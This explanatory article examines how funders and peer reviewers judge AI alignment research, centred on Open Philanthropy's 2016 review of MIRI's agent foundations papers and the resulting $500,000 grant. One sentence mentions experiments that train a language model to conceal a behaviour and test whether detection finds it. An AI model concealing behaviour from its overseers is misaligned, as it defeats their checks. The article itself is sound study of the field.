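# How funders and peer reviewers judge AI alignment research outside their own framework

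## What funders and reviewers are asked to judge

AI alignment is the study of how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, and keep doing it as the systems grow more capable. Researchers broadly agree that a very capable system with the wrong aims would be dangerous, but they agree much less about what such a system would look like inside, how its aims would go wrong, and what work done now would prevent it. A funder choosing between proposals or a scientist reviewing a conference paper therefore often has to judge work based on assumptions they do not share.

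### Agendas and frameworks

An agenda is a research programme with its own account of which problems people must solve to make AI safe. Every agenda rests on a framework, which is a set of assumptions about what future AI will be like, where the danger lies and what counts as progress. Researchers rarely state their framework in full, and a reader from another part of the field can finish a paper without noticing that it has one.

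The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that examined its work in 2016, MIRI spent several years mainly explaining the alignment problem to the public and influential thinkers. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. Its agenda, agent foundations, is a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should reason, decide and trust itself. One topic is logical uncertainty. For example, a reasoner may need to bet on a very distant digit of pi that it doesn't have time to compute. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because the digit is already fixed and the theory gives every such fact a probability of one or zero from the start. Another topic is how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

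The framework behind this work is roughly that any sufficiently capable AI will run into these problems, whatever engineers build it from, and that people who cannot solve them for an idealised reasoner have little hope of solving them for a real one. Progress means producing a sound definition or a theorem where there was only confusion before.

Research on trained neural networks starts with a system that already exists. A team might train a language model to conceal some behaviour, then measure how often a detection method finds it. The working assumption is that dangerous systems will resemble current models closely enough for such findings to apply to them, and progress means a measured effect that other teams can reproduce. One organisation can pursue both this kind of research and mathematical work. In May 2016, for example, MIRI announced a machine-learning agenda to run alongside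 its mathematical one.

### Three questions behind one verdict

A funder says yes or no, and a conference reviewer gives a number. Either verdict can merge the answers to three separate questions.

Funders and reviewers are asked to judge three things. The first is technical merit, meaning whether the work is correct and whether it was hard to do. A specialist in the right branch of mathematics or engineering can judge this without holding any view about the dangers of AI. The second is progress, meaning whether the work advances its own agenda. Judging this takes someone who knows which problems the agenda leaves open, since a difficult theorem can solve none of them while a simple definition solves one. The third is relevance, meaning how much solving the agenda's problems would reduce the risk from AI. That judgment depends on a forecast of what AI will become.

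These questions call for different judges. A professor of logic may be an excellent judge of merit but have no basis for judging relevance. The people who know most about an agenda's progress usually work on it, so they have a stake in the answer. Probably no one has proven expertise in judging relevance. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), GiveWell called it premature to be confident about which research directions would matter. Open Philanthropy judged progress and relevance separately in its 2016 review of MIRI's research, and let outside academics inform only its verdict on progress.

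The answers also combine more like a product than a sum. Difficult, flawless work has no safety value if its agenda would not reduce any risk, and a false proof does not advance even a vital agenda. An applicant who is told only "no" cannot tell which factor the judge thought was close to zero, so they don't know whether to fix the proof, choose another problem or look for another funder.

### Mismatched judgments

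A judgment is mismatched if the reviewer measures the work against a question its authors were not asking, and would reach a different verdict by using the authors' own question. Both conditions are necessary, as an invented paper shows.

Suppose the paper proposes a definition of when a program may safely hand control to a successor it wrote, and proves that a narrow class of programs can satisfy the definition. The paper contains no experiments. Rao, who trains language models, and Lind, a logician, each review it on a scale from 1 to 10.

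Rao gives the paper a 3 because it has no experiments, no comparison with existing methods and no evidence that the idea works at scale. These criticisms are accurate, but the authors wanted to know whether a coherent definition exists, and no training run could settle that. Suppose an editor asks Rao to score the paper again on the authors' question, judging whether the definition captures what safe trust ought to mean and whether the proof holds. Rao finds the definition sensible and the proof sound, and raises the score to 7. The 3 was a mismatched judgment because it changed once Rao judged the paper on the authors' question. If Rao had instead found that the definition approves an obviously unsafe successor, and kept the score at 3, the complaint about experiments would still have been irrelevant, but the judgment would not count as mismatched because the score stayed the same.

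The error can also make a score too high. Lind might give the paper a 9 because the proof technique is new to logic, then drop to a 5 after considering the authors' question and noticing that the definition covers almost no program anyone would want to build. Authors are less likely to complain about a score that is too high.

Reviewers can also understand a paper and honestly disagree about its relevance. Suppose both reviewers have read the paper on its authors' terms and settled on a 7, and a funder then asks them whether to pay for five more years of the same research. Rao advises against it, believing that the dangerous systems will be neural networks that nobody writes line by line, and that theorems about programs that write their successors will not apply to them. Lind is in favour, believing that the problem will arise in some form for any AI able to build its own successor, and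 that it is easiest to study in a clean case. A clearer paper would not resolve their disagreement, because they expect different futures. Rao's objection still judges the research by its own standard, since whoever proposes an agenda as a way to make AI safe has already claimed that its problems matter to safety, and a funder may test that claim.

Scores can vary at random even when the two reviewers share a framework and answer the same question. Rao might give a paper a 7 and Lind a 5 because Lind read it on the last evening before the deadline and lost patience with the notation. A month later, the scores might be reversed. Conference organisers have measured how often reviewers disagree by giving the same papers to two separate committees, and found that they disagreed considerably.

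The remedies differ too. Adding reviewers helps against random variation, because differences in mood and attention tend to average out. It doesn't fix a mismatch if the extra reviewers come from the same field and ask the same question. Ten reviewers like Rao will all give a 3, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. Explaining more clearly what the authors were asking may fix a mismatch, but it may not resolve an honest disagreement.

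Real cases are harder to judge because nobody sees the second score. A rejected author has an incentive to claim that the reviewer used the wrong standard, and the claim is easy to make. A reviewer who thinks an entire agenda is pointless may also write "no experiments" because that is easier to defend, which makes an objection about relevance look like a mismatch of standards.

### How a conference reviews a paper

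Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. The usual procedure, which varies between conferences and years, begins when authors submit a paper without their names on it. The organisers assign it to several reviewers, commonly three or four, who are mostly volunteers and often have their own papers under review at the same conference. Each reviewer writes comments and gives scores before seeing the other reviews. The authors then have a short time to reply, and reviewers may change their scores in response. An area chair, a more experienced researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the reply and recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs then finalise the decision.

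The reviewers' criteria usually include soundness, clarity, originality and significance. Soundness corresponds closely to the correctness half of technical merit. Significance is much looser. It normally means importance to other researchers, and a reviewer can read it as progress on the authors' agenda, usefulness to people who train models, or relevance to AI risk. A paper from an unfamiliar agenda is vulnerable on this criterion, though its authors have a chance to explain themselves before the decision.

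### Who pays for alignment research

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014. The older name applies to everything it did before the change, including its dealings with MIRI in 2016.

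Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of AI safety work by a wide margin. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on course for 2026. Alignment research is only part of that. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a training programme for safety researchers, puts the technical team's grants at over $150 million in 2025. The funder's biggest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment theory and rigorous experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the grant into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

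Governments and AI companies pay for some of the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several public bodies. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised a second round for the summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the institute now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI explained its contribution by saying that the field depends on "independent teams testing diverse assumptions, developing alternative frameworks" and exploring conceptual ideas. It also said that its money would not influence the choice of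 projects.

EA Funds, a group of charitable funds connected with the effective altruism movement, is replacing the fund that makes the smallest grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017, is closing. The new Transformative AI Fund is starting with about $1 million, and its grants will typically be below $150,000. More money may come from other funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists an expected $350 million for 2026 from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, though its compiler warns that the numbers are often best guesses.

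### How a funder reviews a grant

Conferences judge finished papers, while funders mostly judge proposals for work that has not been done yet. Funders can hardly avoid judging relevance, because money given to one agenda is not available to another. Rejection by a funder can also matter more to a small team. Authors can send a rejected paper to another conference, but EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a new organisation can run a pilot at all. Funders have no standard review procedure, and currently use anything from large panels to a pair of colleagues.

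In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, used a panel to award money that Elon Musk had donated for AI safety research. AI experts reviewed a first round of proposals, the institute invited a smaller group to submit again, and a panel decided the allocations at a meeting in late June. Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 projects won funding, including one at MIRI. GiveWell staff attended the meeting, and GiveWell published the case for adding $1,186,000 to the funding. It thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academia nor the existing safety field. This is the opinion of a satisfied co-funder, and readers cannot check it against the rejected proposals because GiveWell did not publish them.

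At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates a grant and writes the case for it, and a typical grant now needs active approval from just one other person. The funder wants decisions to sit with the grantmakers who have the most context, and it also wants to move quickly. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. The arrangement also gives a few people's frameworks great weight. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, says a new AI grantmaker there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Two readers do little to average out individual judgments, so much depends on whether the investigator understands what the applicants are trying to find out.

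The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, does not require its evaluators to agree. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the method. For every application, each evaluator, or recommender, draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding, and revises it in discussion with the others. Tallinn draws similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each recommender. Software simulates many ways of delegating the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the outcome. In 2025 twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, and the fund added up the tracks' proposals and that of a simulated average recommender. The round came to $34.33 million, including $1.607 million for MIRI. Support from a single track could be enough for a grant. AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, got its entire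 $200,000 from one track, while the other two proposed nothing.

Applicants generally answer questions during an investigation, but unlike authors at a conference, they have no general right to read the reviews and contest them before the decision. Open Philanthropy let both the Future of Life Institute and MIRI read its account of their grants before publication, which gave them a chance to correct it, but only after the funder had made its decision.

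## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI up to $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge, because the work often didn't fit into any academic subfield and few people had the background to assess it. So it organised a review of five recent results, and later published many of the reviews along with its reasons for the grant. Three staff members made the decision: Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation; Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for risks from advanced AI; and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director.

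### How the review worked

MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hire was likely to contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

Open Philanthropy's list of five papers differs slightly from the one Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, describes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), so the five were not simply MIRI's best work. Soares had counted two of the five as a single result. He had also put forward a paper, missing from Open Philanthropy's list, on how agents can learn to predict one another. He expected it to impress reviewers more than the theorem-proving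 paper they received.

All five results belonged to highly reliable agent design, part of the agent foundations agenda. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the theorem-proving paper dealt with a system's reasoning about itself.

| Result | State at the time | External reviews | Internal reviews | Reviews made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a theorem prover | Finished paper | 1 | 2 | 3 |
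| Optimal predictors, a Bayesian account of approximation | Unpublished draft | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inductive coherence | Finished paper | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Online learning with unbounded delays | Finished paper | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | Not yet written up | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Open Philanthropy says it commissioned eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Its account of who reviewed which paper adds up to seven external reviews, and it does not explain the difference. It published nine reviews, five external and four internal, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The document covers only the three finished papers, and one of the four advisers did not give permission to publish.

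According to MIRI (2016), the advisers were Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. All four had recently helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on safety problems in machine-learning systems, so they knew the field well but also had a research agenda of their own. Two advisers read each of the four written results. Christiano and Dewey heard a presentation of logical induction in person because MIRI had asked the funder to keep that result confidential.

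The two groups answered different questions, as Beckstead explained to MIRI beforehand in an email that Soares reprints. External reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable and how new, difficult and significant the results were. Beckstead deliberately left AI risk out of significance, which covered only what the results added to the understanding of reasoning under deductive limitations, meaning reasoning by someone who cannot work out everything that follows from what they know.

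The advisers would first judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merit. They would then judge how useful further research of this kind would be in addressing AI risk, taking the agenda's merit into account. In practice, the academics judged technical merit, and the advisers judged progress and then relevance.

Open Philanthropy's form for external reviewers asked how hard it would be for someone else to derive such results, with sample answers such as a month's work for a graduate student. On the advisers' form, comments on difficulty were optional and significance was "most important". Advisers first had to say whether MIRI was addressing a real obstacle to safe AI. They then had to assume that the obstacle was real and say how much the paper did about it. An adviser who thought the whole agenda pointless could therefore still give a paper credit for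 progress. Real disputes usually lack this separate score.

Meanwhile, Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance to safer AI, and had many conversations with MIRI staff. After all the reviews had arrived, the three decision-makers and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) deals with systems that have to trust their own replacements. Its example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. A careful designer would make the system require a proof that the update is safe before installing it. The system then has to infer "this update is safe" from "there is a proof that this update is safe". Logicians call a rule of the form "if a statement is provable, then it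 is true" a reflection principle.

No consistent logical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove the rule about itself, even though the rule sounds obvious. For the false statement 0 = 1, the rule becomes "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1." This amounts to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable, and so that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

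Fallenstein and Kumar got around the limit by using two copies of a logic. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that they worked in HOL (Higher Order Logic), the name of a popular family of proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. They placed an inner copy of HOL inside an outer one and assumed in the outer copy that an infinite set of a certain enormous size, a strongly inaccessible cardinal, exists. This assumption makes it possible to construct, within the outer logic, a mathematical world in which every theorem of the inner logic holds, and to match statements about that world with the outer logic's own statements. Whatever the inner logic proves can then be accepted as true in the outer logic.

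A system that updates itself repeatedly needs more than one such step. If a safety proof assumes *n* of these cardinals, one inside another, the system that accepts the proof must assume *n* + 1. It seems that each version would have to use weaker assumptions than the one before, until none were left.

Fallenstein and Kumar handle this with a technique they call model polymorphism. Write Safe(*t*, *v*) for "version *v*, and any updates it permits, behave safely for *t* updates". A candidate version *v* must come with a proof that, for every number *t*, the existence of *t* nested cardinals guarantees Safe(*t*, *v*). The current version has to stay safe for *t* + 1 updates. Installing *v* uses up one of them, so *v* only has to satisfy Safe(*t*, *v*), and the current version can trust the proof of that by assuming *t* + 1 cardinals. The number of cardinals assumed and the number of updates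 left both fall by one, so *v* can apply the same rule to its own successor.

The paper's one external reviewer admired it. The reviewer roughly estimated that "about 20 people in the world" had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it takes both advanced knowledge of mathematical logic and a talent for writing software. Someone with that background could probably finish the programming in well under a year, though the design decisions were harder to predict. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously built a general-purpose system that could reason about a checker of checkers of checkers, to any chosen depth.

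The reviewer was satisfied that the logical foundations were standard and assumed that Fallenstein and Kumar had tested the software properly. The reviewer's reservations were that they had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program and apparently had not built a working proof checker inside HOL, which any such program would need. The reviewer still called the results an important milestone towards the formal analysis of systems with some understanding of themselves, and recommended support for follow-on work.

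Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge the technical side, although one thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Both thought it made progress on MIRI's problem if that problem was real, but they doubted that it was. One expected future AI to judge its own reliability much as people do, from experience and probability, without running into Gödel's limit. This adviser also doubted that engineers would ever understand practical AI systems well enough to prove strong claims about them. The other expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. This adviser thought theorem-proving AI would probably come much later, if it came at all, and that there would be easier but less satisfying ways around the problem, such as giving a system a fixed, finite amount of trust in its successors.

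One adviser rated the research overall as "fairly typical" of AI safety research, and the other as "less promising than usual". The first thought MIRI's assumptions about future AI were somewhat less plausible than those behind other safety work, but that the case for relevance given those assumptions was considerably stronger. Both advisers had credited the paper with progress on its own terms, so their ratings reflect a real disagreement about relevance rather than answers to different questions.

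### Inductive coherence

Suppose someone must bet today on the output of a computation that would take a thousand years to run. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) asked what would make the odds reasonable. The usual starting point is to require coherent probabilities, which follow two rules. Every theorem gets probability 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. But if a computation eventually finishes, the statement that it gives a particular output is a theorem whenever that output is correct, because a complete record of the run would prove it. Coherence therefore requires giving the correct output probability 1 before the computation has been run, and no program can produce a fully coherent assignment.

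Abram Demski, one of the paper's authors, had earlier proposed using a program that produces a series of estimates instead. Mₙ(φ) is the probability that the program gives to statement φ at stage *n*. Demski required only that the estimates for each statement eventually settle and that the final values be coherent. This requirement is too weak, because a program could give absurd odds on a statement until it found a proof and still settle on the right value.

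Inductive coherence adds demands on the estimates made along the way. They apply to lists of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that some program can write out quickly, which here means in a time that grows only as a polynomial in *n*. There are three conditions:

- Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
- Mₙ(φₙ) settles on some value whenever each statement in a quickly written list provably implies the next.
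- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1 whenever the three lists are quick to write and, for every *n*, one can prove that exactly one of the three statements is true.

The last condition is the main reason the program assigns probabilities approaching 1 to any quickly generated list of theorems, even when their proofs grow much too fast for it to find. Suppose φₙ is such a list and the other two statements are both ⊥. Exactly one of the three is then true at every stage, so Mₙ(φₙ) + 2Mₙ(⊥) approaches 1. Since Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0, Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1. The paper includes an algorithm that meets all three conditions, but a single estimate can take exponential time or longer.

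The external reviewers reported no mistakes but had doubts about the work's significance. Neither estimated its difficulty, as one left the question blank and the other felt unable to judge it. The reviewer who left it blank, who disclosed working on a related problem, could not see why these properties were the right ones to ask for. This reviewer also suspected that no method could determine how close an early estimate was to its final value. If so, someone who needed a probability soon would not know whether to rely on the estimate. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible odds and earlier ones do not, but added that importance was largely subjective and "others might feel differently".

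Both reviewers also objected to the running time. This objection is a borderline case of mismatch. The authors wanted to show that their conditions could be met at all, and a slow algorithm shows that as well as a fast one. But they introduced the paper with computations that would take too long to run, so a reviewer can reasonably ask whether the result helps anyone with limited computing time.

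In the one internal review that Open Philanthropy published, the adviser praised the paper's writing and accepted that faulty reasoning in an AI could be extremely dangerous, though they thought it an unlikely source of trouble. But they did not think the paper did much to reduce that danger. A system could meet the paper's conditions and still be certain, at any given moment, of something it had not proved, so long as it would correct itself with more time. A system that missed some patterns could also be perfectly safe if it was suitably unsure. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now, and cited work on Q-learning, a common method of training AI by trial and error, as research that helps with this. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers had found a correction that also improved performance.

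The adviser rated the paper between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result. The paper does not mention safety, and the adviser left blank the question of how MIRI connected it with risks from AI.

### Online learning with unbounded delays

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) approached the same general problem through statistics. Their learning algorithm uses the results of small computations to predict those of larger ones. For example, the *n*th entry in a series might record whether the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7. Each answer takes longer to arrive than the last, but the algorithm should learn that about one digit in ten is a 7 and assign a probability of about 10% to those it cannot yet compute.

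Researchers in this area usually let a learner consult a set of forecasters, or experts, and measure its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best expert. A good learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. Garrabrant and colleagues used a coin game to show that this measure fails when the delay before forecasters see outcomes grows without limit. The game uses the result of one fair coin for a single round, the next coin for 10 rounds, the next for 100, and so on. Forecasters make all their predictions about a coin before they see how it landed.

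The best a cautious forecaster can do is predict heads with probability 0.5 every time, which loses 0.25 a round under the paper's squared-error scoring rule. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails. After four coins there have been 1,111 rounds, 1,000 of them on the fourth coin, and the cautious forecaster has lost about 278 points. The gambler has lost at most 111 if the fourth coin came up heads, and at least 1,000 if it came up tails. The latest coin always accounts for about nine-tenths of the rounds so far, so the lead keeps switching and nobody can tell from the totals who is the better forecaster. If a second gambler always bets on tails, one of the two gamblers will be well ahead of the cautious forecaster after every coin, and no learner can keep its average regret close to zero.

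The authors' algorithm, EvOp, compares experts only on predictions made after seeing the result of the previous one in the comparison. In the coin game this leaves one prediction per coin, and the gamblers lose their advantage. If some expert makes the best possible predictions on part of the series, EvOp's losses on that part converge to the expert's. This guarantee does not apply where no expert is that good. The authors warned that their bounds on convergence time were very weak, and they did not consider the algorithm practical.

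One external reviewer checked the proofs in detail and found gaps serious enough that the written proof did not establish the main result, though they suspected that considerable effort could repair it. (Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax" and said MIRI had added clarifications.) This reviewer thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor with the right knowledge could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. They called the negative result trivial but said that neither it nor the positive result had appeared before. They found it odd, "if not self-defeating", to assume unlimited computing power when the whole problem arises from a shortage of it.

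The other external reviewer was even harsher, writing that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". They found the setting too general to be useful and expected no significant work to come of it. They too wanted tighter proofs, and they doubted the argument about the coins because they believed that the cautious forecaster's average regret does vanish in expectation.

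That objection depends on when one chooses the best expert. If one averages each expert's losses over all the ways the coins might fall, the cautious forecaster comes out best and the reviewer is right. The paper's formula picks the best expert after the coins have landed, when some gambler is always ahead, so the claim holds under the paper's definition. The reviewer used a different definition, but their main complaint was that the setting is unrealistic, so correcting this would probably not have raised their opinion much.

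The two reviewers also disagreed about how original the setting was. The harsher reviewer knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. The reviewer who had checked the proofs pointed to earlier results that allow unbounded delays if they grow more slowly than the number of rounds, a condition the coin game doesn't meet.

The adviser whose review Open Philanthropy published was friendlier to the agenda. They found logical uncertainty very interesting and thought it worthwhile for somebody to explore MIRI's general approach, though they would take a different one themselves. MIRI seemed to want to ensure that a system starts with the right set of possible world models, whereas the adviser would assume the designers had made a mistake and make the system robust to it. After talking with the other reviewers, the adviser added another reason, which they had not previously appreciated, why logical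 uncertainty might matter for safety.

The paper itself impressed the adviser much less. Its guarantee depends on an expert who is right about both short and long computations, and the adviser thought it already obvious that a learner could then generalise from the short ones to the long ones. They doubted that the results were difficult and did not think the results did much to address the real obstacles. They rated the paper either "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance", citing its lack of a technical contribution. So a low rating for relevance did not always come from rejecting MIRI's framework.

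### What the funder concluded

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though it considered the theorem-proving paper a notable exception. The draft on optimal predictors received very mixed reviews.

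Open Philanthropy also reported that the results, taken together, were comparable to what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without supervision for one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time. The estimate is the funder's summary of a conversation, and it is somewhat at odds with the external reviewer's view that only about 20 people were ready to start on the theorem-proving paper. It is a better guide to the advisers' opinion of the results as a whole than to the difficulty of any single one.

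The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought that solutions would be useful but hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Because this judgment is conditional, it is weaker evidence about the work's value if AI took longer or came from other methods.

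The published internal reviews suggest that doubts about relevance do not fully explain the verdict on progress. When asked to suppose that MIRI's obstacles were real, the advisers credited the theorem-proving paper with progress and the other two papers with very little. But judging progress towards a goal requires understanding the goal, and there is less evidence that the advisers did. The adviser on inductive coherence could not say what MIRI hoped the paper would do for safety, and the adviser on delayed feedback was "not entirely sure" and had to guess. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions. It argued afterwards that the two papers mattered mainly as steps towards logical induction.

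Open Philanthropy admitted that it was not confident it fully understood the research. It called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative, and noted that some advisers saw significant value in versions of the agenda if MIRI pursued them effectively. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy allowed that he might understand the alignment problem better than the others. His optimism is harder to interpret because he may have collaborated with MIRI in the past, a possibility that had already affected the choice of papers. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy gave only its broad conclusions and promised more detail later, some of which Dewey supplied in a 2017 essay.

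### Why the grant was $500,000

The doubts about agent foundations were the main reason Open Philanthropy did not recommend $1.5 million a year. It also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and it was concerned that MIRI had little contact with academia and very little practical experience of machine learning. Looking back a year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) also mentioned that it had found the technical quality of the research difficult to evaluate.

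Open Philanthropy saw a case for giving MIRI some funding partly because it was unsure of its own verdict. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when almost nobody else did, and clearly qualified judges were hard to find. If the research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, particularly because traditional sources were unlikely to fund it. The research might also improve. MIRI had just started its machine-learning agenda, which Open Philanthropy had not reviewed in depth because there was hardly any work yet. Open Philanthropy also considered logical induction more impressive than MIRI's older results.

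Much of the rest of the case had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved some support for this. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started. The funder expected MIRI to bring more people into safety research without drawing them away from places where they would do more good. The funder also valued having some people in the field who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches and looked for ways those approaches could fail. Senior MIRI staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and the funder thought they should receive something for it.

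Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for a grant of anything between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because it felt this would best signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all its funding needs. The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget of roughly $2 million, and similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to offer stronger academic researchers in the field, though not the very strongest. It warned readers not to infer that MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs, since the amount also reflected everything else MIRI had done. The size of the grant did not show how poorly most of the papers had fared.

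Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the award to August 2016, and MIRI announced it in September as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year, and it did, for a larger sum. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years, when it would probably want a stronger and more easily checked case that agent foundations was relevant, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or evidence that MIRI was doing good in some other way.

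## The case for trusting outside experts

Open Philanthropy's reviewers were competent and had no obvious wish to see MIRI fail, and most of them were unimpressed. Many funders would count that against MIRI's agenda, and there is a good argument for doing so.

The argument assumes only that good research convinces capable outsiders more often than poor research does, so reviewers can sometimes be wrong. If so, a funder should become less confident in the work each time a capable outsider studies it at length and still sees little in it. How much less depends on how fair and thorough that reader was. A sympathetic specialist who spends weeks questioning the authors provides a lot of evidence, while a professor who dislikes them and skims the abstract provides almost none.

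On this view, authors are also responsible for explaining their work, because they know what they meant and can explain it more easily than anyone else. A funder who didn't expect this of them would find it hard to turn anyone down.

### The case for MIRI's work as Dewey understood it

Daniel Dewey was close to the ideal reader to judge MIRI's research agenda because he had worked with MIRI, took the danger from AI seriously, and had studied the agenda at length. He gave his conclusions in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), warning that parts of the essay would probably turn out to be wrong.

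Dewey describes highly reliable agent design, or HRAD, as an attempt to give a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making. It covers logical uncertainty, self-trust, how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices, and how a system should learn about a world that contains it. Together, these parts would describe an ideal agent, ignoring efficiency. Dewey compares the goal to an improved version of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every hypothesis a program could express.

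He often came away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp reason why this work was necessary. He and his colleagues drafted several detailed arguments, but these neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture MIRI's views. He fell back on a simpler one, which he and Holden Karnofsky put in their own words:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and in many plausible cases nobody will be able to intervene once a system is capable enough.
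2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Without such an account, therefore, catastrophe is likely.

This is an argument for basic science, on the grounds that people who understand what they are building avoid errors they could not have listed in advance. It doesn't include a specific failure that a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent. Dewey acknowledged that basic science had an outstanding record in other fields, citing Maxwell and Turing among others.

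Nate Soares called this a decent summary but wanted to change the third step. He thought mistakes that look small early in a design can make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He also thought a seriously flawed design would most likely fail to work, or be misaligned in a way its developers could easily see. The problem would then be that they could not fix it in time.

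### Where Dewey disagreed

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no account of it that justified confidence. But he doubted that HRAD would supply such an account.

His first doubt was whether the theory would apply to real systems. He tentatively gave this a 25% chance. He had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to explain a problem in it, fix the problem, or design around it. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he could report only that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found it inspiring. Engineers would also have to approximate any ideal theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Much of his 25% came from the possibility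 that advanced AI would look very different from the systems of 2017.

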